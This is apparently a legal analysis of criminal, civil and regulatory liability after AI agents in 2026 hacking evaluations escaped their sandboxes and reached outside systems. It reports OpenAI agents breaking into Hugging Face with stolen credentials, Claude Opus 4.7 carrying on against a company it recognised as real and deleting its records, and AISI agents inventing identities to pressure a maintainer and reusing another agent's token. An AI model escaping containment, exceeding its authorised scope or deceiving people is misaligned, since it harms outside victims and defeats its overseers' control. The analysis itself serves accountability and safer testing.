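The ruling is harder to apply to the tests at Irregular. Irregular's machines sent the traffic to the companies under attack, while Anthropic's model supplied the instructions, much as Perplexity's servers had. By that comparison, Irregular, not Anthropic, accessed the victims' computers. But Perplexity's user had also chosen the task, whereas Anthropic wrote the model's prompt. A court could reasonably find that either company, or both, accessed the computers. AISI both set the task and ran the machines in its tests, so the model developers there have a better argument that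 they accessed nothing.

California's computer-crime statute is broader, because a court can also consider who was "causing the access", which fits Anthropic's role better. But Amazon's claim under that statute failed for the same reason as its federal claim, and the state offences generally require the defendant to have acted knowingly.

If a model is a tool, its reasoning also cannot count as the company's intent. A human employee who recognised a target as a real company and carried on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, would have intended the access, and the employer could be criminally liable too. When a model does this, a prosecutor has to show that someone who ran the test intended the access.

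### Is switching off the safeguards enough?

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it gives a capable model a hacking task, disables its safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks. They rely on section (a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the reckless-damage offence.

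There is decent evidence that people at OpenAI knew of the risk. OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, published in May, that introduced ExploitGym, the benchmark in use when the agents escaped. Seldo reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the paper's hidden flags, but only 120 counted because the model had obtained the other 90 through a flaw it had not been assigned. Using the wrong flaw inside an exercise is very different from breaking into another company, but some OpenAI staff also noticed in May that agents were misusing the package store, and alerts followed in June.

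This evidence concerns recklessness, which (a)(5)(B) requires only for the damage. The access must still be intentional. Under (a)(5)(C), a prosecutor does not have to prove any mental state about the damage, so if disabling safeguards counted as intentional access, the prosecutor could use (a)(5)(C) without proving recklessness. It is harder to prove that someone intended the model to enter a stranger's computer, and the missing safeguards do little to show that intent.

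Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents in which a defendant had not intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988. The program spread much faster than he expected and disabled university and military computers. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

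The security researcher Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and says in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the Morris worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". But Morris released his worm deliberately and wrote it to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in. The *Morris* case is useful to a prosecutor who has already proved intentional access, which is missing here.

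In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner claimed that Porsche's remote software update had damaged his car's system. A federal trial court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent. The ruling came before either side had to prove its case, and it does not bind other courts. Porsche meant to send the update to the car, even if it did not mean to cause damage, whereas a developer whose model unexpectedly enters a stranger's server intended neither the access nor the damage.

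A prosecutor might instead argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that lets a court treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and said recklessness was not enough. An evaluator might meet this test if it suspected its network was online and told staff not to check, but not if it forgot to check. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that such knowledge amounts to intentional access.

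Evaluators routinely run cyber tests without classifiers, and many sandboxes need a route for software packages. If that combination were enough for criminal liability, as the broad version of the argument implies, even a careful operator would risk committing a crime whenever containment failed. Courts are unlikely to go that far because of the rule of lenity.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the risk assessment and approval behind every decision to reduce safeguards. This is sensible, but those records would also show a prosecutor which warnings the company had received.

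### An escape, a misconfiguration and an open connection

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), written before the appeal ruling, distinguishes between a user ordering a hack, a user giving vague instructions that lead to one, and an agent doing something its operators neither anticipated nor authorised. Prosecution is easiest in the first case and hardest in the third.

The escape of OpenAI's agents mostly belongs in the last group. The agents clearly lacked authorisation, since they used other people's credentials and exploited weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems, but intent is harder to establish. Alston & Bird says earlier warnings, disabled controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis, and OpenAI had all three. But OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about before it resumed testing on 7 July, which looks more like poor judgement than an intention to break into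 Hugging Face. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if someone had seen the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue, but nobody is known to have done so.

The misconfiguration at Irregular may be the weakest criminal case of all, although it superficially resembles an ordered hack because the model attacked a company with the name in its instructions. Irregular owned the simulated network and had agreed to the attack. Criminal law can transfer intent when someone aims at one victim and hits another, but in those cases the intended act is already a crime, and here it was lawful. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection, so failing to check it suggests carelessness.

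At AISI, someone did choose to give the agents internet access. Most of what that access allowed, such as reading public pages and downloading tools, was authorised. An agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer deceived a person and probably broke a website's terms, but this alone is not breaking into a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol's reuse of another agent's exposed access token comes closer to a break-in, because a token can give access to a private account.

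AISI's prompt did not explain what agents could do on the open internet, which fits Alston & Bird's scenario of vague instructions. A court might then ask whether unauthorised access was so foreseeable that running the test amounted to knowing participation. That would be hard to argue for a first incident. If AISI had repeated the test unchanged, it would have been harder for it to claim that it did not expect the result.

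Being a public body would not automatically protect AISI. The Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. AISI is neither, although it could try to claim immunity as part of a foreign government.

### The order to prioritise prosecutions

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) was issued a month before the Hugging Face breach. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases under the CFAA, two fraud statutes or other federal criminal laws in which someone uses AI to "illegally access or damage" a computer. These cases specifically include using AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

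The order directs the attorney general but cannot change the offences, and its use of "illegally" presupposes that a violation has already occurred. The order also gives private parties no right to sue. Its effect is to give federal prosecutors a stronger instruction to look for conduct that was already illegal. That is a smaller change than Cohen and colleagues describe when they suggest that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

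Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before OpenAI admitted its role, according to Above the Law. No federal charge over the 2026 test breaches had become public by mid-November. The law firms that have written about these cases know of no court decision on how to determine intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

State officials have been more active, but mostly under other laws:

- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated consumer-protection law, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports.
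- A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- California's Department of Justice also subpoenaed OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* calls it "the DOJ", which should not be mistaken for the federal department.

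California followed its subpoena with a civil suit on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The reported claims include a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless". Hawley's description is political, and even a court finding of recklessness would not establish the intentional access that the CFAA requires.

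### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. They need not be targeting a particular computer, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an evaluator had chosen the victim. But most accidents would not qualify, because the offence requires intent and knowledge.

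*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that OpenAI does not appear to have had the intent section 1 requires. It identifies a possible gap in the law where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause harm.

Section 3 partly closes the gap, because it covers reckless as well as intentional impairment of a computer. It also applies to people who cause an act to be done, which could include setting an agent to work, but they must know that the act is unauthorised. Much as under (a)(5)(B) of the US statute, a person who is reckless about the damage can be liable, but not if they were merely careless about the intrusion. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers serious damage to, for example, human welfare or national security, and also requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised.

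Because AISI works in Britain, the Act could cover its tests even when the affected computers were abroad. AISI knew its agents would use the internet, but a prosecutor would have to show that someone at AISI knew the agents would do something unauthorised online. The prompt listed several systems as off limits, which is evidence against that. AISI is also part of a government department, and British statutes generally do not bind the Crown unless they say so or clearly imply it. A prosecutor might therefore have to charge individual officials.

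The Computer Misuse Act has no counterpart to section 1030(g), so even if a British court convicted someone over a failed test, the Act itself would not give the victim a claim for damages.

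## Who pays an outsider harmed by a test

An outsider who cannot prove that anyone intended an intrusion will usually have to rely on negligence, the general legal claim for harm caused by carelessness. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express expect most civil suits over AI breaches to depend on it. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The rules vary by jurisdiction. California law matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, and English law matters most for AISI.

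### The duty to a stranger

In California, a company that an evaluator's model attacks by mistake can bring a negligence claim even though it has no contract with the evaluator, and even if the evaluator has never heard of it. The state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) courts have made exceptions only when public policy clearly supports them.

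The most important consideration is whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the evaluator could not have named the victim. If an unfiltered model has instructions to break into a computer and a route to the internet, it could foreseeably break into the wrong computer. Foreseeability gets easier to argue as incidents accumulate. Irregular could argue that nobody had seen such a failure before Claude attacked a company in January, but an evaluator that repeated the mistake today could not make that argument.

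### What a reasonable evaluator would have done

To prove a breach, the claimant must show what a reasonable operator would have done differently. That is simple in Irregular's case, because nobody checked the supposedly offline environment by trying to load a web page from inside it. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, so a claimant would probably focus on the shared credential, the misjudged alert in June and the decision to restart on 7 July. AISI chose to allow internet access and had nobody watching the evaluation as it ran.

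A defendant cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm forecast and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

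Courts often admit voluntary safety codes and government recommendations as evidence of reasonable care, and the jury decides how much weight they deserve. The US agencies' Key Practices are expressly not legal guidance, but an expert witness could still cite their advice to test controls before relying on them. The defendant could respond that the advice is qualified by the words "where possible". Breaking a safety statute is more serious because California law then presumes negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. The frontier AI laws do not describe a safe test environment, so they offer little basis for the presumption.

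The US and Australian guidance came out in the autumn, so it is weak evidence of what a reasonable operator would have done in July. For the summer's incidents, a claimant could instead cite the sandboxing toolkit that AISI published in August 2025, or the operator's own procedures. Courts treat internal rules as evidence but not as the legal standard, since a company could otherwise protect itself by writing none.

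Under California and federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove earlier negligence, because allowing this would discourage people from fixing hazards. An outsider attacked in the spring therefore could not use Anthropic's August ban on internet access to prove that the earlier tests were careless. The ban could still help show what other evaluators should do now.

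Outsiders also have to prove all this from records the operator holds. Law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts need not always examine an AI system's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This inference normally requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm, so Anthropic could blame Irregular's network, and Irregular could blame Anthropic's model. California's Supreme Court relaxed the requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) for an unconscious patient who could not know which of several medical staff had injured him. A hacked company knows just as little about what happened, but a court might not extend the exception to it because it was never in the defendants' care.

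### A worked example of the Hand formula

Judge Hand also gave courts a way to think about how much precaution is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Hand reasoned that leaving it unattended was negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, the comparison is with the part it removes.

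Anthropic's July review found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model reached outsiders' systems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of those runs caused a loss of $1 million:

(6 ÷ 141,006) × $1,000,000 ≈ $43 a run

On these figures, a precaution that would have prevented every such loss was required if it cost less than about $43 a run. Many precautions cost far less per run because one check covers a whole batch. If 3,000 runs use the same network configuration, their expected loss is about $128,000. Paying an engineer $500 to test that configuration would be justified even if the test reduced the expected loss by only 1%, or about $1,280. Paying someone $200 to watch each run would not be justified, because the expected loss per run is only about $43.

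The conclusion about live monitoring depends on the choice of incidents and unit. The next table keeps the assumed loss at $1 million per unit.

| What counts as one loss | Number | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| An incident in Anthropic's July review | 3 in 141,006 runs | $21 |
| A run that reached outsiders | 6 in 141,006 runs | $43 |
| A company or system that was compromised | 17 in 141,006 runs | $121 |
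| A run at AISI that went out of scope | 10 in 122 runs | $82,000 |

The AISI figure is unrealistically high as an estimate of damage, because AISI found no resulting harm. But it suggests that a $200 observer would be well worth the money for a difficult hacking test with open internet access, even if the average loss were a small fraction of $1 million. An evaluator should therefore apply the formula separately to each type of test.

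The runs are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same fictional company name, so one name check might have prevented all four. If the average rate is right, this dependence does not change the expected loss of $43 a run, but it makes the rate less certain and lets many losses happen at once. If each run in a batch of 1,000 has an independent 1-in-23,501 chance of causing a $1 million loss, the batch will most likely cause one loss or none. If all 1,000 depend on the same gateway, there might instead be a 1-in-23,501 chance that every run causes a loss, totaling $1 billion. The expected loss is about $43,000 in both cases, but few evaluators could pay $1 billion.

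The rate is also not a safe predictor of the next model's behaviour. Anthropic's July count missed a seventh run and mixed many kinds of evaluation, most of them presumably offline. Newer models may be better at escaping but, judging by Anthropic's simulations, less inclined to cause severe harm once outside. A court would also ask what the operator could reasonably have known before the test, when these figures did not exist.

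Juries rarely calculate negligence in this way. The formula is most useful for identifying precautions, such as the connection test, whose burden is so small that skipping them would be negligent under any plausible estimate.

### Would the precaution have prevented the harm?

The claimant must then show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. This should be easy for most of the Irregular incidents, because an offline model could not have reached the victims. Stopping OpenAI's run in June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible got out through a different flaw after a restart. A stronger argument is that OpenAI should not have resumed testing until it had changed the design of the package store or put another barrier behind it.

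A defendant may also blame weaknesses in the victim's security, such as those that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face. In California, this defense could reduce the award without eliminating it. If Hugging Face had lost $1 million and a jury found it 20% at fault, it could recover $800,000.

### The obstacle of purely financial loss

In negligence cases, courts readily award compensation for physical injury and property damage. They are much more reluctant to do so for purely financial loss, meaning loss that results from neither, because judges worry that a single careless act could otherwise create an almost unlimited number of claims.

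California's Supreme Court took this position in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles had forced thousands of households to leave the area, and local businesses sued for lost income. The court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property, and the businesses had no special relationship with the gas company. A shop that loses sales because a model has disabled its software supplier would face the same problem.

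English courts make a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from metal it was unable to melt while the power was off.

An intrusion into a computer is hard to classify as either property damage or purely financial loss. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted could argue that the model damaged its database. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which concerned a different legal claim, California's Supreme Court accepted that impairing a computer's functioning could count as harm to it. That helps a victim whose machines stopped working properly. But copying a file damages nothing, and the cost of investigating an intrusion, which was probably the main expense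 for several of the 2026 victims, looks purely financial.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, compensates claimants for the cost of investigation, but only if they can prove intent. A company with good evidence of carelessness and a real loss could therefore recover nothing under either law.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers would plainly qualify. He also proposes that, after such behaviour, a claimant should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence that the duty was breached. That would help an outsider who has only its own logs. Courts would still need to decide who could claim, since one attack can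 affect the hacked company's customers and their customers as well. The gas leak decision suggests that California's judges would be cautious.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are dangerous enough that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, lists six factors that courts weigh in deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". The factors give mixed results for hacking tests run with the safeguards off.

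| Factor | In favour of strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Models reached outsiders from several test environments in 2026 | Anthropic's July review found only six such runs in 141,006 |
| Harm likely to be great | A model could break into a hospital or power company | The known damage in 2026 was modest |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | OpenAI's agents used a flaw that it did not know about | A simple check would have revealed Irregular's open connection |
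| Not a common activity | Few organisations test the most capable models without safeguards | Companies routinely pay people to attack computer systems |
| Unsuitable location | A connected sandbox puts strangers within reach | Location means little on the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Outsiders bear risks they never accepted | Tests can reveal a danger before a model's release |

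Porcaro (2026) argues for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, notes that developers describe models as increasingly good at breaking out of sandboxes and their own safeguards as imperfect. He argues that if some risk remains however careful a developer is, the developer should pay for any resulting harm. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out from cutting-edge research what counts as reasonable care.

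Courts have resisted this reasoning when ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner found no reason to doubt that careful maintenance could prevent such leaks. The Irregular incidents look rather like that leak. OpenAI's second escape is a better candidate for strict liability because the agents found a flaw nobody had known about, although a further barrier might have stopped them. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

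Porcaro acknowledges the more basic limitation that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft or financial loss. The newer *Restatement (Third)* refers expressly to a significant risk of "physical harm". Strict liability would spare an outsider from proving a breach of duty, but after several of the 2026 incidents that breach would be easier to prove than a recoverable loss.

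Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits that a developer creates but cannot charge for. A hacking test may warn the public about a dangerous model while earning the developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for every accident regardless of care, it might run fewer tests. Porcaro would presumably reply that the company the model happens to attack should not bear the loss for the public's benefit. That objection is fair, especially when the developer could buy insurance or pay the victim as part of the cost of testing.

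Ramakrishnan does not think negligence is sufficient either. He warns that the prospect of liability under any rule discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In July, Anthropic searched its old runs and told companies about intrusions they had not noticed. A developer that expected each discovery to bring a lawsuit would have a reason not to run such a search. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

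In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the related concern that negligence leaves some harmed outsiders uncompensated if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to them. An operator that isolated its sandbox properly, monitored it and stopped the test promptly might owe nothing to a company that its model still damaged.

### When a developer answers for its contractor

A company that hires an independent contractor is not ordinarily liable for the contractor's carelessness. If Irregular alone was at fault for the open connection, an outsider could not make Anthropic pay merely because Anthropic had commissioned the test. There are exceptions in US law:

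- **The company's own negligence.** It chose an incompetent contractor, for example, or gave it careless instructions.
- **Retained control.** The company kept control over part of the work and exercised that control carelessly.
- **Especially dangerous work.** The work involved a particular danger that called for special precautions, and the contractor failed to take them.

The exception for dangerous work fits a hacking test fairly well, because the risk that the model will attack the wrong computer comes from the work itself, and the customer knows about that risk when it orders the test. The exception is also less demanding on the customer than strict liability, because the claimant must still show that the contractor was negligent.

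An outsider might not need any exception, because Anthropic did much of the work itself. It supplied the model without classifiers and wrote a prompt that described the network incorrectly. A claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have asked for proof of isolation before doing either. Anthropic would answer that it reasonably relied on a specialist. This answer becomes weaker the more often a developer has learned of failures at its contractors.

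If a California court found both companies negligent, the outsider could collect all of its economic damages from either. Suppose those damages are $1 million and the jury finds Irregular 70% at fault and Anthropic 30%. The outsider could collect the full $1 million from Anthropic, which would then try to recover $700,000 from Irregular, subject to any indemnity between them. This protects the outsider if Irregular, the smaller company, cannot pay. The Indian Express quotes an expert who compares such disputes to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product while the shop pursues the manufacturer.

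Under English law, too, a customer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's fault, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). The exceptions are narrow, so a claimant there would probably do better to try to show that the developer itself was negligent.

### The defence that California removed

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. When a claimant alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law therefore covers a contractor or institute that uses a model in a test as well as the developer that trained it.

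AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. A claimant who sues in negligence must still prove every element of the claim. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

These arguments may be hard to distinguish from the prohibited one. OpenAI could not deny responsibility on the grounds that its agents attacked Hugging Face by themselves, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the flaw the agents used to get out. That is also an argument about the agents' independence, put in terms of foreseeability.

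FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has expressed a similar view. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that he rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. His remarks do not bind any court, and he left open whether an innocent user should pay for an unforeseen result.

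### Suing a public evaluator

The US government is harder to sue than a private company. An outsider harmed by a test that a federal body such as NIST ran would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act allows negligence claims but not strict liability claims, as the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). It also generally excludes claims that arise abroad and claims based on the negligence of government contractors.

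The Federal Tort Claims Act's most important exception protects "discretionary" decisions. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy told the employee exactly what to do. An employee who ignored a mandatory step had no discretion, so the exception does not apply. If the employee had a choice, the government is immune when that choice involved policy considerations, such as balancing safety against the value of a realistic test.

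Vague guidance therefore helps a public evaluator avoid liability. If a rule let an official allow internet access whenever they thought it justified, the official's decision would probably be immune from suit. But an outsider could sue if staff skipped a connection test that a binding rule required every network to pass before a run.

Britain gives its government less protection. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be, so AISI has no general immunity from civil claims. The UK Supreme Court held in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) that public bodies usually owe the same duty as anyone else when their own actions cause physical injury. Courts are more reluctant to review high-level policy choices, which might include a decision to study hacking by AI but probably not a failure to watch a particular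 run. A claimant against AISI would still have to overcome the rule limiting claims for purely financial loss.

American victims would probably have to bring that claim in Britain, because US law generally makes foreign governments immune from suit in US courts. The law has an exception for some injuries and property damage that occur in the United States. But in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court refused to apply the exception to a Maryland man's claim that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrongdoing had taken place abroad. In a test run by AISI, part of any wrongdoing would also take place abroad.

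### The EU directive and unreleased models

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers will be liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must implement it in national law by that date. Axios notes that the directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

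An outsider attacked during a test could have difficulty claiming compensation, because a manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. OpenAI's internal research model was running on the company's own network and was not intended for release, so the defence would probably succeed. The defence is less certain to succeed for an unreleased model that a developer supplies to an evaluator inside the EU. The claimant could argue that supplying the model for commercial use, even free of charge, placed it on the market, or that its first use put it into service.

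The second difficulty is that only natural persons can claim under the directive, and most of the known victims in 2026 were organisations. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim. Nor could its employees claim for damage to equipment used exclusively for work, because the directive excludes such property. The directive covers injury, damage to other property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A patient injured when a model shut down a hospital's computers might have a claim, and so might someone whose family photographs a model deleted.

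Companies will still have to rely on each member state's ordinary liability law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some of those cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that had not itself been hacked, filed the first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. It sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

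LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing agents to do so. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI's staff acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST criticises OpenAI for disabling cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended.

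The lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a private party to sue over unlawful business practices if it has lost money or property because of them. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where an association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI may argue that LASST chose to get involved and lost nothing because of the breach.

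LASST also relies on AB 316, but the law does not fit its claim well. AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, and LASST's harm is the cost of its own response. LASST also cannot use AB 316 to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion. OpenAI could deny knowledge without arguing that its agents were responsible for themselves.

The nonprofit LASST is seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents, but not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face will not receive any money even if LASST wins. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

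Public authorities have brought broader cases. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Lotz and The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The request is part of a wider case about ChatGPT and cites the attacks on Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government website.

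California's suit of 16 November deals more directly with test environments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure sandboxes. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

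The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. This claim fits a hazard that threatens many people, because the state can ask a court to end the hazard without proving each victim's loss. If the court ordered OpenAI to secure its test environments in specified ways, the order would impose binding containment requirements, but only on OpenAI.

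California also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property acquired through unfair competition. None of these remedies is ordinary compensation for a company that had to investigate an intrusion.

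OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. After the filing, IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law.

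Four nonprofits want to extend this approach to the wider industry. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The published November document has no case number and does not name Irregular, even though models from four of these developers got out through Irregular's environments.

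### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing was made public on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, and that models could take unintended actions, such as gaining access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its contractual caps on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to The Free Press Journal. The company considers it unsettled how existing laws apply to agents and whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. That classification could determine whether a claimant can use product liability rules or must prove negligence.

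These warnings mainly concern agents that work for customers, and the caps would not bind an outsider attacked during a test. The prospectus could help the victim of a later test, because Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it had not foreseen a model entering a stranger's systems. The prospectus is not an admission of liability, though, since companies routinely list many risks to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

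## Proposals to put test infrastructure under oversight

Most of the liability rules an outsider could use apply only after a model has done harm. By December 2026, legislators, developers and researchers had proposed ways to supervise tests before any harm occurs and to make failures more expensive. None of the US federal proposals had become law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

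### Reporting incidents and near-misses

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged the government and AI companies to publish more about incidents involving unwanted agent behaviour. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported him.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to register with the department and tell it within 72 hours about any "imminent enumerated risk". The government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If "enumerated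 risk" has a similar threshold, an evaluator that found an open internet connection would probably not have to report it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from the summer.

A reporting rule for test environments could instead use the US agencies' definitions of a control incident and a near-miss, and require operators to notify victims as well as the government. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to file a report in May, two months before its agents reached Hugging Face, and a regulator could have asked why the package store was still in use. The rule would have helped less with Irregular's open connection, because nobody noticed it until July, although the hacked companies might then have been told sooner. AISI published an account of its incident within about two weeks without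 such a rule. Frontier Security's leaked answer key would count as a near-miss at most.

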